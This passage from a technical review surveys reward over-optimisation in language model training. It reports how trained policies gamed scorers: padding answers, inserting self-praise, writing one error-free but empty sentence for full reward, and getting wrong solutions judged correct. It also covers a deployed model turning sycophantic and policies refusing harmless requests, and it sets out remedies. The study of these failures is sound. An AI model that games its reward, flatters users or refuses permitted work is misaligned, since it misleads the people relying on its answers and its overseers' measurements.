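If the learned score reverses the order of the best tenth of answers, it does little harm, because the policy still gives answers from that tenth. Once the policy gives only those answers, the reversal can't push its win rate below 90%. Placing one terrible answer in 200 at the top does much more harm, and the harm grows with the divergence. The true quality of the highest-scoring answers therefore matters most. Distinguishing excellent answers from very good ones is useful, but keeping bad answers out of the top group matters more.

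Scorers do seem to be less reliable on better answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone and checked how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's own choice between two answers. They agreed on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure can be below 50% because ties counted as disagreements, and two good answers will often meet the same criteria and get the same score.

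### Whether selection is safer than training

Wahi examines three ways of using a score (training the weights, selecting among samples and revising a stored prompt) and finds that how far each one moves the policy is not enough to determine which is safest. The argument for judging by distance is that, if the danger lies in the highest scores, the method that moves the policy least should be safest. This would favour best-of-n, which has a fixed bound on its divergence, over training, which can move the policy much further.

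Distance from the original policy limits how much the proxy's overestimate can grow. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width $W$, the average overestimate can grow by at most $W\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$ compared with the original policy. For best-of-n, this limit is $0.31W$ at n = 2, $0.56W$ at n = 4 and $0.96W$ at n = 16. By 16 samples the limit is almost useless, because the overestimate can never grow by more than $W$ anyway.

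A policy that moves further from its starting point can also exploit the proxy's errors less. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely answers, one of which the proxy overrates by one point. A policy that moves 0.280 nats away from that answer has a smaller overestimate than one that moves 0.013 nats towards it.

Wahi's larger example has five possible answers and two faulty scorers. Nobody trained a model for it, but the results are exact.

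| Answer | Original probability | True quality | First scorer | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The original policy has an average quality of 0.31. The first scorer overrates two rare answers. Under this scorer, best-of-n reaches an average quality of 0.68 at n = 8, but falls to 0.35 at n = 64 and approaches 0.10 as n grows further and it returns answer e almost every time. The ideal KL-penalised policy also improves and then worsens as the penalty weakens, peaking at 0.67 and falling to 0.40 at the weakest penalty Wahi tried. A stand-in for prompt revision, which can shift the probabilities in only one direction and by a limited amount, ends at 0.60 because it cannot concentrate on answer e.

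The second scorer overrates the most common answer, and all three methods then make answers worse. With best-of-n, quality drops to 0.18 at n = 2. With the limited prompt method, which looked safest before, it falls to 0.04, because keeping changes small does not protect against an error that the policy already makes half the time.

Best-of-n has one advantage over training when errors are rare: it can make an answer at most n times as likely as it originally was, however high the answer scores. Suppose the rare paracetamol answer, originally given one time in 200, scores 6. Best-of-16 and training with a penalty of $\beta$ = 0.8 both raise the average score of ordinary answers to 2.5. Best-of-16 returns the rare answer 8% of the time, while the ideal trained policy gives it 66% of the time. An answer with an original frequency of one in 200 would turn up early in a training run.

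The experiments with real models are less favourable to selection. When Gao and colleagues compared selection and reinforcement learning at the same proxy score, the two looked fairly similar. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but later reached a higher peak in the gold score. Their scorers may have had few of the extreme errors that hurt training most, or PPO's gradual updates may have avoided them.

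Stored prompts carry a different risk because one short instruction can change every later answer, although people can easily read the prompt and undo a change. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the rate at which a judge model accepted the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt included vocabulary that the judge was more likely to accept, but the system's precision in identifying defects, which was its job, had not changed.

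When the scorer's worst errors involve rare answers, selecting from a few samples is safer than training, because the samples will seldom include one of those answers. This advantage shrinks as the number of samples, n, grows, and it does not exist for errors that the policy makes often.

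## Over-optimised answers observed in training experiments

Proxy and gold scores diverge in real training runs much as in these worked examples, and the answers show what the policy learned to do. Some answers exploit the scorer's errors, which can happen with any learned score. Others have more of the rewarded attribute but are worse in ways the score doesn't measure, which is the particular risk of attribute scores.

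### True claims that miss the question

The clearest example comes from a reward for factual accuracy. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long factual answers, first by fine-tuning and then with GRPO. Their scorer splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. If the results support $F$ of the $T$ claims, the accuracy reward is $F/(T+1)$. Separately, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's for overall helpfulness. The table gives averages over six sets of questions.

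| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

In an early experiment, the researchers asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The policy replied that he was an immigration attorney, gave no details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A better fact-checker would not lower that answer's score, because the facts are correct. Rewarding detail as well made the problem worse, because true but irrelevant general statements raise both scores.

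Chen and colleagues also report that a policy rewarded only for factuality learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers, because it is easier to get one safe claim right than fifty. The accuracy-only policy in the table did not lose detail, since its answers contained more supported claims than the original model's. The +1 in the formula may have helped, because an answer with one correct claim scores only 1/2, while an answer with fifty scores 50/51.

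Adding a reward for relevance brought the win rate back above 50% with almost no loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that the earlier drop in win rate came from what the first reward did not measure. But no people rated the answers, and the final accuracy figures come from a version of the fact-checker that supplied the reward.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A rubric with many criteria should leave less out than a single attribute does. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this protects against over-optimisation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted list of yes-or-no criteria. A judge model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, whose verdicts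 matched those of stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The others used GPT-OSS-120B, whose verdicts matched on 92% of criteria in each subject.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the independent check; the panel never supplied rewards. To find judge errors, they had the panel grade the same answers against the same rubrics, so that any disagreement came from the judging. To find gaps in the rubrics, they had the panel compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it.

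They measured judge errors every 25 training steps. Let $N_i$ be 1 if the training judge credits criterion $i$ now but did not at the previous check, and let $J_i$ be 1 if all three panel judges reject that credit. With criterion weights $w_i$, the exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}$$

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
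| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, only 35% of the newly earned medical credit and 25% of the science credit had support from any panel judge. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 72% and 85%. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points under GPT-4o-mini, although the panel scored their answers higher overall.

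The exploitation rate could also rise without the policy getting better at exploiting the judge's errors. The policy writes new answers for every check, so some criteria gain credit by chance, and these make up a larger share of new credit once real progress slows. HealthBench, which was not used in training, gives better evidence of harm. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain while the training reward kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

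Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, such as when an answer gives the daily limit for paracetamol but omits the gap between doses. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions.

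The study also offers a warning sign that needs no stronger judge. The policy writes answers $o$ to a question $x$ with the rubric $C$ in its prompt, and the researchers compare the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, that it gives those answers without and with the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

The gap closes as the policy learns to write what the rubric asks for without being prompted. The gap correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97, and under GPT-4o-mini it stopped closing within 100 steps of the peak in that score. Because the gap is measured with answers written to the rubric as the ideal, it cannot be used to detect what the rubric leaves out.

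The rubrics did leave something out. In the medical run with the better judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The panel also rated separate qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
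| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest rise for safety disclaimers (25.6% to 60.4%). The share of avoidance criteria met fell slightly. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found better coverage together with less appropriate advice.

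The panel's factual correctness scale counts false claims, so a longer answer gets a lower mark than a shorter one with the same error rate. The fall in this score therefore doesn't mean that individual claims became less reliable. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training, answers that met more inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher. The panel was also instructed to mark down long lists with several errors, which favours the original model's shorter answers. A patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false claims.

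On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, even as the HealthBench score rose. HealthBench helps to expose judge errors but can miss this kind of gap, because about three quarters of its weight is on inclusion. A better training judge also reduced the gap, more than halving the fall in overall rating in medicine and cutting it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. All these results come from one training run per setting.

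### Biases planted on purpose

A real judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe its score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

They define hacking as training that raises the average of $B$ while average true quality stays flat or falls. To make hacking visible, they introduced one known bias at a time. One judge scored answers against the rubric, a second judge checked for a chosen feature, and any answer with that feature earned an extra 0.5. They used the rubric score without the bonus to measure quality.

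Wang and colleagues planted four biases other than judges' known preference for long and flattering answers: biases towards particular words, warm closing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and medical tasks, using Qwen3.5-27B as both judges. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which it began and how far the benchmark score (IFBench for instructions, HealthBench for medicine) differed from that of a policy trained without the planted bias.

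| Planted bias | Task | Start of hacking | Early odds ratio | Benchmark difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closings | Medical | 68 | 1.02 | −4.2 |
| Particular words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 | −3.0 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 | −6.0 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 | −6.0 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 | −11.3 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 | −9.6 |

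The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in poor answers. Training reinforces everything in a good answer, which may be why features that were more common in good answers generally spread early. Self-praise took the longest to spread and did the most damage. The pattern is only suggestive, because there were just six runs.

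Hacking is defined here as starting once the bonus has noticeably raised average scores and the feature is common among top-scoring answers, even if quality has not fallen. The two medical policies with early hacking still finished slightly above the untrained model on HealthBench (43.2 and 44.4, against 42.8), so the bias prevented most of the improvement they could have made. A bonus of 0.5 is also large, since Wang and colleagues counted any answer with a rubric score above 0.5 as a success.

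A general benchmark could fail to reveal the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to varied requests, the self-praising instruction policy scored 10.5, and the untrained model scored 10.3.

To test whether hacking could be detected from training logs, Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores, but not the separate quality score. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is and writes code to check. Across the six runs, its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the format bias, which spread gradually. A general coding agent using the same language model was off by 33 steps. A simpler monitor, which judged samples from one training step at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and giving it the training scores did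 not help.

This result is good evidence that the agent can work out what went wrong after a run has finished. It is weaker evidence that the agent could give early warning, because the agent had the logs of the whole run. The comparison also doesn't measure false alarms, because all six runs contained hacking.

### High scores for reasoning that solves nothing

Some scorers rate each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used two of these scorers to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. They tracked both the reward and the share of correct final answers. The Skywork scorer estimates the chance of eventual success, and the reward was its score for the last step. The Qwen scorer is designed to find the first mistake, and the reward was its lowest score for any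 step.

During training with the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning, because the solutions were still wrong.

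With the Qwen scorer, which measured freedom from error, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy stopped solving the problems and answered every one with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Even a perfect error detector would give this answer full marks, because it contains no mistake.

The policy could hardly solve these problems before training, so the experiment shows that reward can rise without any improvement, but gives little evidence of how much a capable policy would lose. It also shows the limits of testing a scorer on fixed text. In an earlier test, rewording ordinary solutions changed the scores of the Qwen scorer and a larger Skywork model by less than 0.1 in most cases, which suggested that style hardly mattered. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) similarly reports that judges that reasoned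 before scoring were more accurate on fixed answers than judges that gave only a verdict, yet usually trained worse policies. Larger judges, however, trained better policies.

### Recurring symptoms

Smaller experiments and case reports add further examples of what over-optimised answers look like:

- Padding and needless caution both appear in the sample answers in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), including overlong replies about Christmas traditions and cactus care.
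- In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had accidentally learned to favour apologies. The policy kept apologising until training collapsed.
- Policies in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refused harmless requests or gave the same high-scoring template whatever the input. Comparison with the starting model showed that reinforcement learning had created new failures as well as leaving old ones in place.
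- *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques like those of human reviewers. When the reward measured how many of the human points it covered, it wrote far too many critiques. Under a reward that also penalised unmatched points, it eventually repeated identical ones.
- In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy that graded its own solutions learned to write wrong ones that still got a "Yes" from the evaluator. Accuracy collapsed late in training as the reward continued to rise.
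- Legal answers in *Better Call Reward* (2026) gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words during GRPO training, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The policy got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 went the other way.

The apologies and the "Yes" verdicts for wrong solutions are scorer errors, which a reward model for overall preference could make just as easily. The excessive number of critiques did cover more of the human points, so the scorer made no error there. In that case, as with the facts about immigration law and the sentence that contained no mistakes, the policy exaggerated the rewarded attribute and neglected one that the score left out. Length is harder to classify because it can come from a scorer's bias towards long answers or from an accurate measure of coverage. A perfect scorer would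 remove only the first cause.

The number of training steps does not reliably predict when the decline starts. In the legal experiment, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, out of 476 steps. In one medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked around step 240, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

### Two cases from ChatGPT

An over-optimised model may also have been released to the public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

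The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have worsened the sycophancy in some cases. A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

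The account shows that the update included a reward based on user ratings and that the usual checks did not stop the release. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The trial was also a weak check on the new reward because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

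OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the ratings caused the sycophancy. It calls the explanation an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part". It reports no version trained without the new reward, no measurements of sycophancy and no weights for the different signals. It also doesn't show that the proxy rose as quality fell during training, so the cause could have been a badly chosen mix of rewards instead of too much optimisation. If the ratings did cause the sycophancy, the failure resembles neglect of an off-target attribute, since users may really have liked the answers when they rated them.

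A later case, involving a reward for one attribute, provides better evidence about cause. OpenAI trained its models with a reward for the style of a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the models began to use goblins and gremlins frequently in their metaphors. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as other answers.

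In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems. Mentions of these words rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, although OpenAI applied the reward only with the prompt. An exaggerated attribute can therefore appear in answers to prompts that don't ask for it. OpenAI suspects that the words spread partly because later fine-tuning data included the models' own answers.

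### Training that did little damage

Some studies report few side effects. *RLVER* (2025) trained models for empathetic conversation with an emotion score as the reward and found no sign that the models raised their scores by writing more. The version that reasoned before replying was less wordy than the version that did not for most of training. This is evidence against padding, but not against other shortcuts such as excessive agreement. Wang and colleagues' policy also did not exploit two of the planted biases, warm closings in instruction following and the three-part format in medical answers. They suspect that the policy wrote such answers too rarely in those settings for training to reinforce them, so longer training might have changed the result.

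Performance can also fall after training on an attribute because of the training conversations rather than the attribute. Earlier work had found that making models warmer made them less accurate. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations, once with the original replies and once with the replies rewritten to be warm. Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics fell from 0.39 to 0.25 with the original replies but was 0.41 with the warm ones. A DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 0.82 to 0.55 with the original replies and 0.59 with the warm ones. Much of the loss therefore came from the conversations, which were unlike the test questions. Without the comparison with the original replies, the researchers would have attributed that loss to warmth.

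Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset that resembled the tests more closely, and most of the losses shrank or disappeared. One loss that remained was on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated view under pressure. All three models scored lower on MASK after warm training than before it (Llama fell from 0.50 to 0.27), and lower than after training on replies whose tone varied with the subject. This dataset had no neutral version, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. The models also learned by imitating rewritten replies, which optimises a model less strongly than reinforcement learning against an empathy score would.

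## Ways of limiting over-optimisation

Most remedies either rely less on the highest scores or make the scores more accurate. More accurate scores do little to protect a quality that the score doesn't measure, since a better clarity scorer still won't detect a wrong dose. To protect that quality, the developer has to add it to the reward or optimise less.

### Selecting less sharply

Soft best-of-n samples n answers as usual but doesn't always return the one with the highest score. It returns answer $i$ with probability

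$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the method chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. With the original four paracetamol answers as samples and a scorer that measures clarity, the method returns the crisp overdose answer 52% of the time at $\lambda = 1$, while ordinary best-of-n returns it every time.

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and $\lambda$. Khalaf and colleagues propose an alternative, Best-of-Poisson, that has only one. For each prompt, it draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. The resulting policy is very close to the ideal one for the KL-penalised objective. With scores converted to percentiles and the average score held equal, their divergences from the original policy differ by at most 0.007 nats. A developer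 can therefore try different strengths of KL penalty by changing $\mu$, without training a policy for each. However, the number of samples varies between prompts. With $\mu = 3$, the average is four, but 5% of prompts get only one.

Best-of-Poisson is no safer in itself, because its gold score also rises and then falls as $\mu$ grows. The protection comes from choosing the setting well, which Khalaf and colleagues do with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a set of answers with both proxy and gold scores. If $q(u)$ is the gold score of an answer at proxy percentile $u$, the average gold score under best-of-n stops rising where

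$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

Solving this equation finds the best n only if the curve has a single peak, and some scorers' curves don't. Computing the average gold score at many values of n from the same data is about as easy and doesn't require a single peak.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy equal to the gold score except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relation. With the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ had an average gold score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50. They also trained small proxies on a larger reward model's preferences. Tuning $\lambda$ kept the gold score at its peak in cases where it had risen and then fallen. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best $\lambda$ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

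Tuning n requires a set of gold scores, and a small set may not be enough. In the earlier example, one paracetamol answer in 200 cited an invented NHS update and always got the top proxy score, so the best n was about 11. A random set of 100 answers has a 61% chance of containing no such answer, and tuning would then select the largest n available. With 1,000 answers, the chance is below 1%. It would take less work to score 1,000 answers with the proxy and have a pharmacist check only the top 20.

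### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

Reinforcement learning usually uses a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the starting model, but in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments the penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. A likely reason is that the penalty depends only on how much more probable an answer has become, whether or not the scorer overrates it. Suppose the answer with the invented NHS update and a sound answer start out equally probable and get the same score. They then get the same penalised reward, so training reinforces them equally. The penalty can stop the policy sooner, but it doesn't direct training towards better answers.

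In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2022 set-up with openly available models and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the preference pairs. With a single scorer, a penalty weight of 0.2 prevented the decline but significantly limited how high the gold score rose. This fits the view that the penalty works like early stopping, although they didn't compare gold scores at equal divergence.

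*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can also fail completely if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. For example, raising the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to 1% increases the KL divergence by only 0.08 nats. If the scorer overrates that answer by 1,000 points, the average score rises by about 10. A scorer whose output always lies between 1 and 5 can't make an error of that size, which is one advantage of keeping attribute scores on a fixed scale.

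### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

A penalty can do more if it depends on how uncertain the score is. Coste and colleagues estimated this with an ensemble of five scorers, trained on the same data with different random starting values and a different order of examples. The scorers should agree on familiar answers and differ more on unusual ones. The researchers tried the mean of the five scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

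$$R(x,y) = \bar{r}(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big(r_i(x,y)\big)$$

Suppose the five scorers give the invented NHS update 6, 5, 1, 2 and 1, and all score a sound answer at about 2.5. The invented update has the higher mean, 3.0 to 2.5. The sound answer ranks higher if we use the minimum score instead, or if we apply the variance penalty, which at $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers the invented update's score to 0.8.

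In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over single scorers when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, averaging the scorers' outputs still led to over-optimisation, but taking the lowest score or penalising variance between scorers did not. Under PPO, those two methods reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of the weight needed with a single scorer, prevented it with no notable loss in performance.

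An ensemble of five scorers requires training and running all five, and it doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. If the training data favour official-looking citations, every scorer will probably learn to favour them too. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

A newer method needs only one scorer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small second network $P$ to predict the scorer's internal vector $h$ for answers that the policy typically writes. The network should predict badly on unusual answers, so its squared error serves as a penalty:

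$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - h(x,y) \rVert^2$$

Yu and colleagues call their method caution, in contrast to curiosity, a method in which some reinforcement-learning systems reward the same kind of error as a sign of novelty. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers to each question and trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy (%) at the best n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

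| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Score and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty cut the loss from over-optimisation from 7.7 points to 1.5 and also raised the peak. On the two harder sets, ignoring the scorer and picking the most typical answer worked best. This may be partly because typical answers follow the required format. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the scorer gave the highest score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the format. In another, the penalty favoured a short, correct answer that followed it.

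The network shouldn't predict too well. The two versions with the lowest prediction error led to slightly worse final accuracy than the four simpler ones, probably because the more accurate versions also predicted unusual answers well. Caution requires no new labels. It adds two passes per answer, which take about as much compute as scoring the answer.

When used with attribute scores, the method could penalise good answers for being unusual. For example, an answer about paracetamol that is correct, complete and plainly worded may be rare. The method would also fail to penalise a fault that appears in half of the policy's answers.

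### Capping each attribute score

Some attributes are worth raising only up to a point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues look for the level of each score past which the gold measure falls, and stop rewarding the score there. In simplified form, training adjusts the weight $w_k$ on each attribute according to the gap between its cap $\theta_k$ and its current average score $\bar{s}_k$:

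$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \eta\,(\theta_k - \bar{s}_k)$$

The weight grows while the average is below the cap and shrinks while the average is above it, at a speed set by the step size $\eta$. When the score is accurate but the policy's answers have too much of the attribute, a smaller n or a stronger KL penalty can also help, but a cap limits only that attribute, so the others can keep improving.

The right cap for one attribute depends on how the others change with it. Suppose a one-point rise in either coverage or detail makes an answer 50 words longer, and answers get worse once they have grown by more than 150 words. If detail stays the same, coverage can rise by 3 points. If each point of coverage also raises detail by half a point, it adds 75 words, so coverage can rise by only 2 points. A developer who measured the caps separately and set both at 3 points would allow 300 extra words,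 twice the 150-word limit.

Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between scores shifted these levels considerably, so they also developed a way to search for the caps during a single training run. The search needs repeated gold measurements. Their tests used automatic text metrics and a small dialogue model, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

### Repairing the scorer

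Attribute ratings can make an overall preference score harder to exploit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two linear layers on top of one language model. One layer learns an overall score from preference pairs, and the other learns attribute scores from human ratings $t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(w^{\top}\big[f(x,y^+) - f(x,y^-)\big]\Big) + \big\lVert W^{\top} f(x',y') - t \big\rVert^2$$

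Both losses shape the internal vector $f$, and the two datasets needn't contain the same answers. The overall score alone was about as robust as the average of the overall and attribute scores, so a developer can remove the attribute layer after training.

To test the scorer on unfamiliar prompts, Zhang and colleagues trained it on one preference collection and optimised a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts from another. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold score, which kept rising under PPO and under best-of-n up to n = 405. The gold score fell under best-of-n with an earlier remedy that also trained the scorer on text generation, and under PPO with another that scored length separately. Averaging two separately trained models helped under PPO but did worse than the plain scorer under best-of-n, because the attribute model was weak.

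Joint training may help less with better scorers. When Zhang and colleagues built the scorers on a 7-billion-parameter model, neither the plain scorer nor the jointly trained one showed clear over-optimisation on unfamiliar prompts, although joint training still gave a higher gold score. They also prove that an answer with overall score $r$ has an average attribute score of at least $cr - \varepsilon$, for some constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. The theorem assumes bounded internal vectors, so some such $\varepsilon$ always exists, and the bound guarantees little unless $\varepsilon$ is small. An answer can also have a good average despite a very low score on one attribute.

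Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, change a finished scorer without training it. They collect pairs in which the scorer prefers a flawed answer to a good one and average the differences between the internal vectors, which gives one direction for each kind of flaw. If $P$ is the projection onto the space spanned by these directions, the final layer's weights $w$ become

$$w' = w - \alpha P w$$

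With $\alpha = 1$, movement along those directions no longer affects the score. Liu and colleagues chose an $\alpha$ between 1.1 and 2.5 for each scorer, so their edits reversed the effect.

The researchers tested the method on pairs of good and flawed answers, covering 13 kinds of flaw. For the legal and policy questions, lawyers drafted or revised the good answers, and a language model added one flaw to each while keeping the length about the same. On the targeted flaws, the eight edited scorers chose the good answer more often, by an average of 21.1 percentage points according to the paper's summary or 24 according to its results table. Fine-tuning on the same kind of pairs produced a much smaller improvement. On the other flaws, five scorers improved and three got worse by up to 1.9 points.

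The edit takes little compute and doesn't slow down scoring, but it removes only flaws that someone has examples of. Liu and colleagues didn't use the edited scorers for selection or training, where a policy might exploit other flaws. The same formula should apply to a linear attribute probe, for instance to make an accuracy score less sensitive to clarity, though they didn't try that.

Developers can also retrain the scorer on the policy's new answers. The more the policy exploits an error, the more examples of it there are to label. About five in 1,000 ordinary answers to the paracetamol question would cite the invented NHS update, compared with about 270 in 1,000 answers returned by best-of-64. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues retrained the scorer about once a week with new human comparisons.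 Each round needs more labels, and the new scorer may have new errors. Retraining also works only if the labellers notice the fault. If they don't look up the citation, the new scorer will learn from their labels to reward it too.

### Changing the rubric

When a rubric supplies the reward, a developer can fix gaps in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault, such as correctly naming Paris as the capital of France but placing it in Asia. A judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds.

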